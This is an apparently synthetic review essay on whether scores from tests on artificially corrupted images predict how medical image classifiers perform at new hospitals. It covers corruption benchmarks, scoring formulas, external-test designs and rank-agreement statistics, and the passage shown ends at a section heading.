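# Do Synthetic-Corruption Scores Predict Medical Imaging Failures at New Hospitals?

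## What is being compared and why it matters

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a tissue slide, and gives a score for each disease it has been trained to recognise. Developers usually train a classifier on images from one hospital or a few, then test it on other images from the same places. When the model moves to a hospital with different scanners, patients and record-keeping, its accuracy can change, often for the worse. Developers can measure this change directly by running the model on images from the new hospital that experts have already labelled, but few teams have such images. Many instead use an easier test, in which they blur the images they already have, add noise, change the brightness or compress the files, and then measure how well the model performs. A corruption score summarises the results across all these alterations in a single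 number.

The substitution matters most when someone has to choose. Suppose a team has five trained pneumonia models, and a hospital wants to use one but has no labelled images. The five perform almost equally well on the team's own test images, but on degraded copies of those images, one model keeps nearly all its accuracy and another loses a good deal. The team can install the model that kept its accuracy on that evidence, or install none until someone pays radiologists to label a few hundred local X-rays.

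### One chest X-ray model through three tests

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, ran every test relevant to this report on the same chest X-ray models. One model was a DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network. They trained it on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford Hospital, to recognise 14 labels, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding".

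A *clean test* uses unaltered images from the same hospitals and devices as the training data. For this model, those were 38,240 other CheXpert X-rays. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The DenseNet's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.88 on both labels, depending on the patient group.

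A *corruption test* repeats the clean test on artificially altered images. Islam and colleagues altered contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma (which lightens or darkens the mid-tones) at several levels of severity, keeping the patients and labels the same. AUC held steady in most cases, but at a fixed cut-off the model detected a different share of sick patients and wrongly flagged a different share of healthy ones.

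An *external test* uses real images from a hospital or device not in the training data. Here the images came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital. The DenseNet's AUC for "no finding" fell to between 0.81 and 0.84, while its AUC for pleural effusion rose slightly, to between 0.88 and 0.90. AUC had stayed mostly flat in the corruption tests, so no one would have expected either change from those results alone.

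Such mixed results are common, so the phrase "failure at a new hospital" needs to be used carefully. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it at Stanford and in Hanoi. Averaged over the findings that each pair of sites shared, AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is probably due in part to cleaner labels, which make a model look better. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels.

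AUC can also hide a failure that a clinic would notice at once. At Stanford, the same model still ranked patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) above patients without it reasonably well, with an AUC above 0.82. But the share of edema cases it caught dropped from 0.424 to 0.008 at the cut-off Chapagai and colleagues had tuned on NIH images. A *cross-site failure*, a real loss of performance when a model moves to a new hospital, may therefore show up on one measure but not another, and a corruption score can at best predict the measure it was built from.

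### Three claims about what the score predicts

The claim that corruption scores predict performance at new hospitals can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The *size claim* is that the loss under corruption is about as large as the loss at the new site. If true, it would support decisions that depend on the size of the loss. For example, a clinic that requires an AUC of at least 0.85, and has a model that scores 0.88 on the clean test, needs to know whether the loss will be 0.02 or 0.06. This is hard to predict from a corruption test, because the developer chooses how strong the blur or noise is, and stronger settings generally lower accuracy more. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, point out that a weak alteration may have little effect and a strong one may produce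 unrealistic images.

The *loss claim* is only that the score predicts whether performance will fall, not by how much. If it holds, the score would be enough for a hospital to decide whether to install a model now or pay for local labels first. False reassurance harms patients, while a false alarm only wastes some radiologists' time. Performance can also rise at a new hospital, but a corruption test will seldom predict this because most corruptions make images worse. In one set of chest X-rays, Stammel and colleagues found that moving models between two makes of scanner lowered performance in one direction and raised it in the other. Simple image alterations did not predict the rise.

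The *ranking claim* is that the model with the best corruption score will also do best at the new site. It would support only the choice among the team's five models, the best of which may still be unfit for use. Corruption scores can overestimate or underestimate every model's performance loss by a factor of several and still rank the models correctly.

Some invented figures show how far the claims can come apart. Take three models that all have a clean AUC of 0.90:

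| Model | Change under corruption | Change at hospital X | Change at hospital Y | Change at hospital Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| B | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| C | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

At hospital X, the corruption test ranks the three models correctly but greatly underestimates their performance loss. At hospital Y, it predicts the average loss exactly but reverses the ranking, so a team that relied on it would install the worst model. At hospital Z, it identifies the best model but predicts losses that do not occur.

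The invented models tie on the clean test, so the one with the smallest loss also has the best result. That is not usually the case. A model that starts at 0.92 and loses 0.05 still scores higher than one that starts at 0.88 and loses 0.02, so the hospital wants the first model even though it is less robust. Stammel and colleagues make such distinctions unusually clear by separately reporting the average error in the predicted change, how often the predicted direction was right, and how closely the models' rankings on the two tests matched.

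### What changes between hospitals

How plausible each claim is depends on what differs between two hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts these differences by where they enter the process that turns a patient into a labelled image. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses that scheme to describe the differences in a real case, where a mammogram model trained at Duke University was tested on images from Emory University and from the vendor iCAD.

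An acquisition shift is a change in how the images are made. About 80% of Duke's test images came from GE machines and the rest from Hologic, while all of Emory's came from Hologic. The patient mix also differed, with women aged 50 or under accounting for 17% of the test images at Duke and 30% at Emory. Disease frequency differed too. Cancer was present in 36 of 78 cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 at iCAD.

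Labelling practice is the easiest of these to overlook. One radiologist judged the edges of every mass at Duke, while several did so at Emory during routine screening. The model's AUC for classifying those edges fell from 0.95 to 0.63 at Emory. Its AUC for malignancy, which is determined by biopsy, fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74. The samples are small (49 patients at Duke, 58 at Emory) and the margins of error for malignancy overlap, but Moffett and colleagues think disagreement between labellers probably played a significant part in the edge results. Castro and colleagues add a fifth kind of change, in which the same disease looks different in different populations.

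Generic corruptions imitate only the acquisition shift, because the corruption test changes only the images. It applies a corruption such as blur to each image in the clean test set and keeps the original label. The patients, the proportion who are ill and the labeling criteria all stay the same. The test therefore cannot reveal that a model will fail because the new hospital's patients are older or because its radiologists label images using a different definition of disease.

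Differences in disease frequency between hospitals can inflate a model's score, and synthetic corruption may not reveal this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% did. Sorting the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Their network could use this shortcut, because similar networks could tell the two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 at Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. Blurring the pooled images would not change the difference in pneumonia rates, so the network could still use the shortcut as long as it could recognise the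 hospital.

Moving a model to a new hospital also tends to change several things at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on scans of mostly younger patients from a high-resolution research MRI scanner, then used at clinics with weaker scanners and a different range of ages. The model may wrongly learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Acquisition shift alone includes more than blur and brightness. *RadEdit* (2023), which uses generated images to test medical models, lists patient positioning and the markings on an image among the things that vary with scanner and protocol.

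### Where corruption tests came from

The method began with everyday photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet photographs. Some corruptions were camera or file defects, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, and others were snow, frost and fog. Most earlier work on robustness had studied adversarial tampering, but they wanted to measure how well classifiers cope on average with ordinary bad images. They argued that better results on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions were many and varied, and they asked researchers not to train on those corruptions.

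Medical researchers adapted corruption benchmarks by replacing defects such as snow and fog with ones found in medical images. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) used stain deposits, air bubbles and the black corners of a dermatoscope's view, among others. They drew on earlier corruption benchmarks for skin images, tissue slides and blood microscopy to cover 12 datasets and nine types of imaging. They offered the benchmark as a test of robustness to "real-world artifacts and distribution shifts", but did not compare its scores with results at outside hospitals. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 175 sets of corrupted test images to address the broader question in its subtitle, whether models that link images with text are "truly generalizable".

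The strongest claim that synthetic corruptions can replace real test images comes from outside medicine. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark paper that covers models for street scenes, reports a very strong correlation between average results on synthetic corruptions and results on real images of night, snow and fog. It concludes that researchers need not collect such images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also finds strong agreement on average, but weak agreement for brightness and fog individually. Street scenes are also a favourable case, because fog is the kind of change a synthetic corruption can imitate, while a new patient population is not.

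Synthetic-corruption tests appeal to medicine mainly because labelled images from other hospitals are expensive and difficult to get. Labels require experts or laboratory tests, and *Chinese expert concern and consensus on applications of artificial intelligence* notes that in cancer imaging the reference answer often comes from pathology, which is expensive and invasive to obtain. Privacy rules, institutional policies and incompatible systems make it hard to share images between centres, according to *Assessment of the Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Impact of AI*, a review of liver imaging. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* shows the shortage of outside data: only 40 of 213 studies tested a model on an independent dataset, and most of those 40 merely used another public benchmark, sometimes a later edition of the one they had trained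 on.

Hekler and Buettner (2026) make the most careful case for corruption tests in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. They call validation at several sites the gold standard. For researchers who cannot get data from several sites, they recommend synthetic corruptions as "an intermediate approach" that cannot replace real-world validation but is preferable to evaluation at a single site alone. To support this, they cite the ImageNet-C paper, which is about photographs. Even this modest advice depends on an empirical premise, that a corruption score carries information about the new hospital that the clean test lacks.

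## Setting up the corruption test and the external test

Checking that premise requires two results for each model, one on corrupted images and one on images from a new site. Both tests involve choices, and some of these can change which model looks best even before anyone collects outside images.

### Which corruptions to include

Medical benchmarks either use a separate list of corruptions for each type of image or apply one list to every type. Di Salvo and colleagues took the first approach in MedMNIST-C. For example, they darken retinal photographs but never brighten them, and they add four kinds of noise to chest X-rays but none to tissue slides. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* introduced MediMeta-C, which applies the same seven corruptions to blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans. The paper also criticises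 MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images and its reliance on corruptions specific to one type of image.

A shared list of corruptions makes results comparable across types of image and saves the developer from guessing which artefacts a new hospital will produce. But some of the corrupted images are implausible. For example, zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, has no obvious counterpart in a chest X-ray.

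The kind of corruption that does more damage seems to depend on the task. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 12 generic corruptions and 28 specific to one type of image, such as metal streaks in CT scans. When models had to outline organs or lesions, 9 of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to one image type. When models had to answer questions about an image, two generic corruptions, motion blur and Gaussian blur, did the most harm. However, a corruption can hurt every model badly without helping to predict which one will fail at a new site.

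A long list of corruptions can still lack variety, because some corruptions test much the same thing. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured this overlap on everyday photographs. They counted two corruptions as overlapping if training a model on either one also made it more robust to the other. On that basis they sorted 40 corruptions into six categories. Five had an obvious theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour), and the sixth was a mixture.

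They then checked the categories on 21 models by correlating the accuracy each model lost to different corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.67 for two corruptions from the same category, so a model that lost little accuracy to one usually lost little to the other. For corruptions from different categories, it was 0.10, which is almost no relation.

Sets of corruptions also predicted real changes better when they covered more categories and covered them evenly. Laugros and colleagues generated thousands of random sets and measured how closely models' results on each set correlated with the same models' losses on five collections of real images, including sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles. With six corruptions per set, the mean correlation was 0.67 if they came from two categories and 0.72 if they came from all six. With 12 corruptions covering all six categories, the correlation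 was 0.74 for evenly divided sets and 0.68 for the most uneven ones.

These gains are modest, and sketches of household objects are very different from X-rays taken on another scanner. Existing benchmarks also did better than the new sets at tracking ImageNet-V2, a collection made by repeating the process that produced the original test photographs. This exception matters because, of the five, ImageNet-V2 arguably comes closest to the case of a second hospital taking the same kind of picture.

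The point about balance is safer to apply to medicine because it is partly arithmetic. MedMNIST-C's list for chest X-rays has 13 entries: four kinds of noise, one blur, two digital artefacts, and six changes to brightness, contrast or gamma. A plain average over that list counts noise four times and blur once. A developer can avoid that weighting by averaging within each group first, then across the groups.

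### How strong to make them

Most benchmarks follow ImageNet-C in using five severity levels, but the numbers 1 to 5 have no fixed meaning. Blur at severity 3 may do far more damage than noise at severity 3. Cui and colleagues tried to make the levels comparable using the structural similarity index, which measures how closely an altered image resembles the original (1 means identical). For each corruption, their software searches for the setting that brings the index into a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. This equalises how much the image changes, but not necessarily how much diagnostic information it loses. For example, shifting an image sideways, one of their generic corruptions, can lower the index a lot while leaving the lesion fully visible.

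Expert judgement is a more direct check. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, built a benchmark for digital pathology with nine corruptions at five severities. They applied it to PatchCamelyon, a collection of lymph-node tissue images, and LocalTCT, a collection of cervical cell images. They made all 45 corrupted versions of three images from each collection and showed experts the resulting 135 images per collection. The experts judged 127 of the PatchCamelyon images and 130 of the LocalTCT images likely to occur in practice.

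The experts could still correctly recognise 118 and 127 of them. They got 17 PatchCamelyon images wrong, and it is hard to count a model's failures on those against it. Other teams could easily copy this check, preferably with more than three originals per dataset. But it only tests whether an image could plausibly occur, and a plausible image may still be very rare at the hospital in question.

The number of severities also matters. Stammel and colleagues used a single setting for each corruption, such as multiplying brightness by 1.5, and chose settings stronger than those developers typically use in training. They note that the best setting probably varies with the corruption, the dataset and the model. Using several severities avoids relying on one guess, but the strongest levels can then dominate the average. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the gaps between ways of adapting a model widened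 as severity rose. If the new hospital's scanner is likely to differ only mildly, the ranking at severities 1 and 2 is worth checking separately.

### Averaging or taking the worst case

Nine corruptions at five severities give 45 error rates for each model. Zhang and colleagues define *corruption error*, or CE, as their plain average:

CE = sum of the error rates over all types and severities ÷ (number of types × number of severities)

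Averaging keeps any single odd corruption from deciding the result, but it also treats all corruptions as equally common. Hendrycks and Dietterich start from a definition that weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, but their benchmark weights all 15 equally. A developer will rarely know how common each corruption is at a new hospital.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had a CE of 26.87% on PatchCamelyon. Its error rate was 20.99% under JPEG compression but 38.50% under changes of hue. If the new hospital's stain has a different tint, the error rate under hue changes is the most relevant figure.

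Researchers can instead score each model by its worst corruption. This suits a clinic that cannot tolerate even one bad failure, but it makes the choice of corruptions critical, because a single unrealistic one can determine every model's score. The score is also less stable, since it uses only a fraction of the results. It is better to publish the error for each corruption alongside the average, so that a hospital can look up the changes it expects.

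### Absolute or relative scores

CE is an absolute score: it measures how many errors a model makes on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues also define *relative corruption error*, or rCE, which measures how much worse the model gets:

rCE = CE ÷ error on the clean test

An rCE of 2 means the model makes twice as many errors on corrupted images as on clean ones. Zhang and colleagues' results for ten networks on PatchCamelyon show that the two scores can lead to opposite choices. Lower is better in every column, and ranks are in brackets.

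| Model | Clean error (%) | CE (%) | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68 (1) | 26.60 (8) | 2.75 (10) |
| VGG16 | 10.34 (2) | 23.16 (1) | 2.24 (6) |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 10.39 (3) | 24.89 (4) | 2.39 (8) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.76 (4) | 26.19 (7) | 2.43 (9) |
| ResNet18 | 11.12 (5) | 24.84 (3) | 2.23 (5) |
| ResNet34 | 11.22 (6) | 23.60 (2) | 2.10 (4) |
| ResNet101 | 12.00 (7) | 25.15 (5) | 2.09 (3) |
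| ResNet50 | 12.54 (8) | 28.84 (10) | 2.30 (7) |
| ShuffleNet | 13.53 (9) | 26.15 (6) | 1.93 (2) |
| AlexNet | 14.94 (10) | 26.87 (9) | 1.80 (1) |

AlexNet ranks first of the ten models on rCE but ninth on CE. MobileNetV2 has the lowest clean error but the worst rCE. Their error rates on corrupted images are nearly equal, at 26.87% and 26.60%. AlexNet has the better rCE because it made more errors on clean images, so its error rate rose less with corruption.

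The conflict extends beyond those two. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and −1 when one list reverses the other. Across these ten networks, the rank correlation between CE and rCE is 0.09, so the two scores order the models almost independently, even though they come from the same predictions on the same images. The rank correlation between clean error and rCE is −0.81, so choosing by rCE here would tend to favor the models that do worst on ordinary images.

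The right score depends on the claim under test. A team that wants the model with the fewest errors at the new hospital should compare CE with the error rate there. A team that wants to know how far a model will deteriorate should compare the performance loss under corruption with the loss at the new site, calculating both in the same way. Subtraction is often safer than division here, because a ratio exaggerates small changes in very accurate models. An error rate that rises from 1% to 3% gives an rCE of 3, while a rise from 20% to 40% gives only 2. Subtraction does not remove the conflict, because AlexNet still has the smallest loss in the table, at 11.9 percentage points, and MobileNetV2 the largest, at 16.9.

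Comparing published scores requires care because scores with the same name can use different formulas. In ImageNet-C, CE is a model's error on a given corruption divided by AlexNet's error on it, and "relative" CE is the model's rise in error divided by AlexNet's rise. Di Salvo and colleagues used the same formulas for MedMNIST-C, but with an error rate that weights rare and common diseases equally. MediMeta-C instead divides by the error of CLIP, a general-purpose model that links images with text.

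Dividing by a reference model is meant to put easy and hard corruptions on the same scale, but it can also change how models rank. Averaged over the MedMNIST-C datasets, VGG16 lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy under corruption and AlexNet lost 15.8, yet VGG16 got the worse relative score, 114 against AlexNet's 100. This is probably because the relative score averages ratios. Where AlexNet loses almost no accuracy to a corruption, even a modest loss by another model produces a very large ratio.

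### When training resembles the test

Developers routinely train models on randomly altered copies of their images, a practice called data augmentation. If the corruption test uses the same alterations, a good score does not show that a model can handle changes it was not trained on.

Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on training with the same corruptions used to test it. Without augmentation, a ResNet18 had an average AUC of 0.841 on their corrupted images. Training on the benchmark's own corruptions raised it by 0.092. When they left one group of corruptions out of training and tested on that group, the average gain was 0.040. On one set of microscope images, the gain shrank from 0.093 to 0.009. More than half of the original average gain depended on having seen the test corruptions, although some of the shrinkage may reflect training on fewer kinds of corruption.

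MediMeta-C, like ImageNet-C, therefore rules out training on its corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), who worked with everyday images, argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this rule does not go far enough. In one experiment, they trained models on images that included several shifted copies of a picture laid on top of each other. Although no training image had motion blur, the models did much better on it because overlaid copies look like blur.

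Mintun and colleagues then trained models with 512 combinations of augmentations. For each combination, they measured how close its nearest match came to each test corruption. Error tended to be lower when the match was closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Only a small share of the training images had to look similar to the corruption. When they built a new test from corruptions that looked unlike the old ones, well-known augmentation methods helped considerably less, although some kept part of their benefit.

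If only one of the team's five pneumonia models was trained on blurred and brightened X-rays, it will probably score highest on a test made of blur and brightness, regardless of how it performs at the new hospital. Stammel and colleagues warn that such tests can overestimate robustness, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they left augmentation out of their analysis. The team should list the augmentations used to train each model and exclude any corruption that closely resembles them from the score. Augmentation may well help a model at a new hospital, but a higher score on corruptions similar to its training data is weak evidence that it does.

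### Three designs for the external test

The external test should answer the question the hospital is asking, and the designs in use isolate different things.

Keeping a whole hospital out of training is the most realistic design because everything that differs between the training and test hospitals can change at once. This also makes it impossible to tell from the result which change hurt performance.

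Slides from a new hospital may still come from a familiar model of scanner. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes CAMELYON, a collection of slides from five Dutch centres. Radboud scanned the slides from three of them (Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate) on the same model of scanner. Utrecht and LabPON used two other makes. If a model were trained on Radboud's slides, testing it on Rijnstate's would change the staining and the patients, while testing it on LabPON's would also change the scanner. Comparing the two results would give a rough idea of how much the scanner contributes to any drop in performance.

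*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* uses three of these hospitals for training and an unseen one for testing. It attributes the differences between hospitals to staining, although the scanners differed too.

The second design holds out a device within one collection of images. Stammel and colleagues trained mammography models on one type of machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested them on three others. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the equipment, but patients are not assigned to machines at random. In the chest X-ray collection they also used, 6.1% of the test images from one make of scanner showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% from the other. That difference alone could make a model do better or worse on the second make.

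The third design is to scan the same specimen on different machines. This is practical in pathology because a glass slide can be scanned repeatedly, whereas repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices, using one of the devices twice to include a lower magnification. The patient, the tissue and the correct answer are identical in every scan, so any change in a model's output comes from the scanning.

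Carloni and colleagues measured those changes with the coefficient of variation. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the model's raw scores across scanners by the absolute value of their mean, and they averaged the results over specimens. Before any correction, the averages for five pathology foundation models (large networks pretrained on many slides) ranged from 0.32 to 0.45.

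This measure needs no labels, so it is attractive to a hospital that has none. But it measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that gave every slide the same wrong score would look perfect. It can also be unstable because it divides by each specimen's mean score. A raw score of zero marks the boundary between the two possible answers, so specimens with scores near that boundary have a tiny mean and can dominate the average.

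Rescanning also misses much of the variation between hospitals. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used two rescanning datasets, one with 48 slides scanned on five devices and one with 339 prostate biopsy slides scanned three times each. They point out that the slides were already cut, stained and mounted before scanning, so the test doesn't capture differences in those steps.

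Some teams split their data by appearance instead. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven corruptions and on a split designed to make training and test images dissimilar. Such a split makes the test harder, but poor results on it do not by themselves show a cross-site failure, because the held-out images need not correspond to any particular hospital.

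### Matching the patients

To isolate the effect of a change of scanner, the clean and external test sets should contain similar patients. A matched cohort is an external test set sampled to have the same mix of disease, age or other factors as the clean test set. For chest X-rays, Stammel and colleagues divided images into eight groups by pneumonia status and four age bands. They then drew images at random from the new scanner's collection until each group had the same share as in the clean test set. For mammograms, they matched on breast density because the models had to predict it.

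Matching matters especially for average precision, the measure used for pneumonia. It summarises the share of flagged patients who are ill across all possible cut-offs, and it tends to rise when the disease is more common, even if the model is no better at telling ill patients from the rest. AUC does not depend directly on disease frequency, but it does depend on how difficult the cases are.

Two hospitals with the same patient ages and the same pneumonia rate could still give different results if their doctors order X-rays for different reasons. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) estimated how likely each patient was, before the X-ray, to have a condition. Models generally did worse among patients with a higher prior probability. Performance also fell when Wang and colleagues matched or reweighted patients so that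 prior probability was no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

Matching the patients helps explain a drop in performance, and it makes for a fairer comparison with a corruption test, which never changes the patients. A hospital that wants to know how well the model will work on its own patients needs the unmatched result. Reporting both would show whether the corruption score fails because of the scanner or because of the patients.

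### How many patients, and from how many places

Matching quickly reduces the usable data because the scarcest group limits the cohort's size. If 5% of the clean test images show pneumonia in patients over 80, and the new scanner's collection has only 50 such images, the matched cohort cannot exceed 1,000 images, even if the collection holds tens of thousands.

Stammel and colleagues' smallest matched chest X-ray cohort had 910 images, of which 65 showed pneumonia. For a model with an AUC of 0.85, the 95% margin of error on a cohort like that is about ±0.06 by a standard approximation, which is too wide to distinguish an AUC loss of 0.02 from one of 0.06. Comparing two models on the same images is usually more precise because both are tested on the same difficult cases. A cohort too small to test a claim about the size of the loss may therefore still show clearly which model performs better.

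The relevant sample size is the number of patients, or at least slides, not images. PatchCamelyon's test set has 32,768 small image patches from about 130 slides, or roughly 250 per slide. Patches from one slide share the same patient, stain and scan, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent images.

All of a patient's images must go into either the training set or the test set. Stammel and colleagues split their chest X-rays and mammograms by patient, and Carloni and colleagues kept all scans of a specimen together. *Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* applies the same rule to patches from a slide. If one patient's images are in both sets, the model can do well by recognising familiar tissue. The clean error is then too low, which inflates rCE and makes the performance drop at the new hospital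 look larger than it is.

The external test needs images from more than one hospital, no matter how many patients a single hospital can provide. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared models on public and private images from several countries. No model was best across all findings, countries and levels of disease prevalence, so corruption scores that match the ranking of models at one hospital may not match the ranking at another.

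The measure should also reflect clinical use, because a model with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the cut-off a clinic uses. With cut-offs set to catch 95% of abnormalities, the two best models in that study correctly cleared only 37% of the normal examinations.

### Where the test images come from

A file named "test set" may contain new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, which makes it a clean test rather than an external one. The pathology benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes one test set of each kind, and the two are easy to confuse.

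PatchCamelyon takes its patches from an earlier competition, CAMELYON16. As basveeling documents in *PatchCamelyon (PCam)*, the dataset keeps the competition's division into training and test slides and sets aside 20% of the training slides for validation. No slide appears in more than one part. But the competition used only two hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht, and the organisers' page for CAMELYON16 states that the 130 test slides came from both, so the test set includes no new hospital. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* treats the CAMELYON16 test slides as familiar data and uses 114 slides from a Swedish medical centre as the external test.

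LocalTCT, by contrast, is a real external test, because Zhang and colleagues drew its 32,249 test images from more than six hospitals that had supplied no images for training or validation. It is fairly easy in one respect. The same three pathologists labelled the whole collection, so the test does not include the change in labelling practice that often comes with a new hospital.

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation between corruption error and test error on both datasets, but only the LocalTCT correlation is evidence about new hospitals.

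## Measuring whether the two tests rank models alike

A correlation like the ones Zhang and colleagues report compares two results for each model, one on corrupted images and one on the external test. Several statistics describe how well the two sets of results agree. They can differ widely for the same models, because some bear on the ranking claim and others on the loss or size claim.

### What each measure answers

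*Pearson's r* measures how close the models come to a straight line on a plot of one column against the other:

r = covariance of the two columns ÷ (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The correlation r ignores the overall size of the losses. If every model lost three times as much at the new hospital as under corruption, r would still be 1. A low r doesn't prove that the two tests rank models differently. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, point out that two measures can order models identically even when the relationship between them is curved. They were studying quick scores for choosing which pretrained model to adapt to a new task, a problem with the same structure as this one.

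*Spearman's rho* is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, and with n models, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

*Kendall's tau* compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order on both tests − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Tau is the easiest to explain to a hospital. Without ties, the share of model pairs that the two tests put in opposite orders is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, so a tau of 0.6 means the order differs for one pair in five. On small test sets, two models often get the same number of images right, and these ties pull this version of tau towards zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives the usual remedy, tau-b, which replaces the denominator with √[(all pairs − pairs tied on one test) × (all pairs − pairs tied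 on the other)].

A hospital can't tell from any of these correlations whether there will be a loss or how large it will be. *Direction agreement*, the share of models whose predicted and real changes have the same sign, addresses the loss claim. *Mean absolute error*, the average size of the gap between the predicted and real changes, addresses the size claim.

The three invented models from the first section, A, B and C, show how far these measures can diverge:

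| Hospital | Pearson's r | Kendall's tau | Directions right | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.083 |
| Y | −1 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.027 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.060 |

At hospital Y, the smallest error goes with the worst correlations.

Direction agreement and mean absolute error also need baselines for comparison. If nine models in ten lose accuracy at new sites, a rule that always predicts a loss is right 90% of the time, and most corruption tests predict a loss almost every time. For mean absolute error, the natural baseline is a forecast of no change. At hospital Z, that forecast would be off by 0.020 on average, a third of the corruption test's error.

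### A high correlation and a wrong choice

Suppose a corruption test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the external test ranks them B, A, D, C, E. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order on both tests and two (A with B, C with D) are reversed, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Four models differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4, and rho is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

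A team that trusted the corruption test would install A when B was better, even though both figures look respectable. The figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those give a tau of at least 0.6, so a corruption test with no predictive value would do this well about 12% of the time.

The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 comes entirely from the choice of measure, so one paper's tau can't be meaningfully compared with another's rho. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found differences of up to 0.227 between coefficients calculated on the same rankings. One of those coefficients was a weighted tau, which penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking more heavily. Agostinelli and colleagues favour it because users mostly care about the best few models. Claßen and colleagues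 object that it gives too high a score when one model is far ahead and the rest could be in any order.

A more direct approach is to measure what the wrong choice cost. The *regret* of a choice is the best model's external performance minus the chosen model's. Agostinelli and colleagues use a ratio version, dividing the chosen model's accuracy by the best model's. Here are two invented hospitals that both rank the five models B, A, D, C, E:

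| External AUC | B | A | D | C | E | Regret of choosing A | Average regret of a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Second hospital | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.054 |

Tau is 0.6 at both hospitals. At the first, the model with the best corruption-test score was practically as good as the best model available. At the second, the team would have done almost as well by choosing a model at random. A paper should also report the regret of choosing the model with the best clean-test result, since that is what the team would do without a corruption test.

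### Clean-test performance as the baseline

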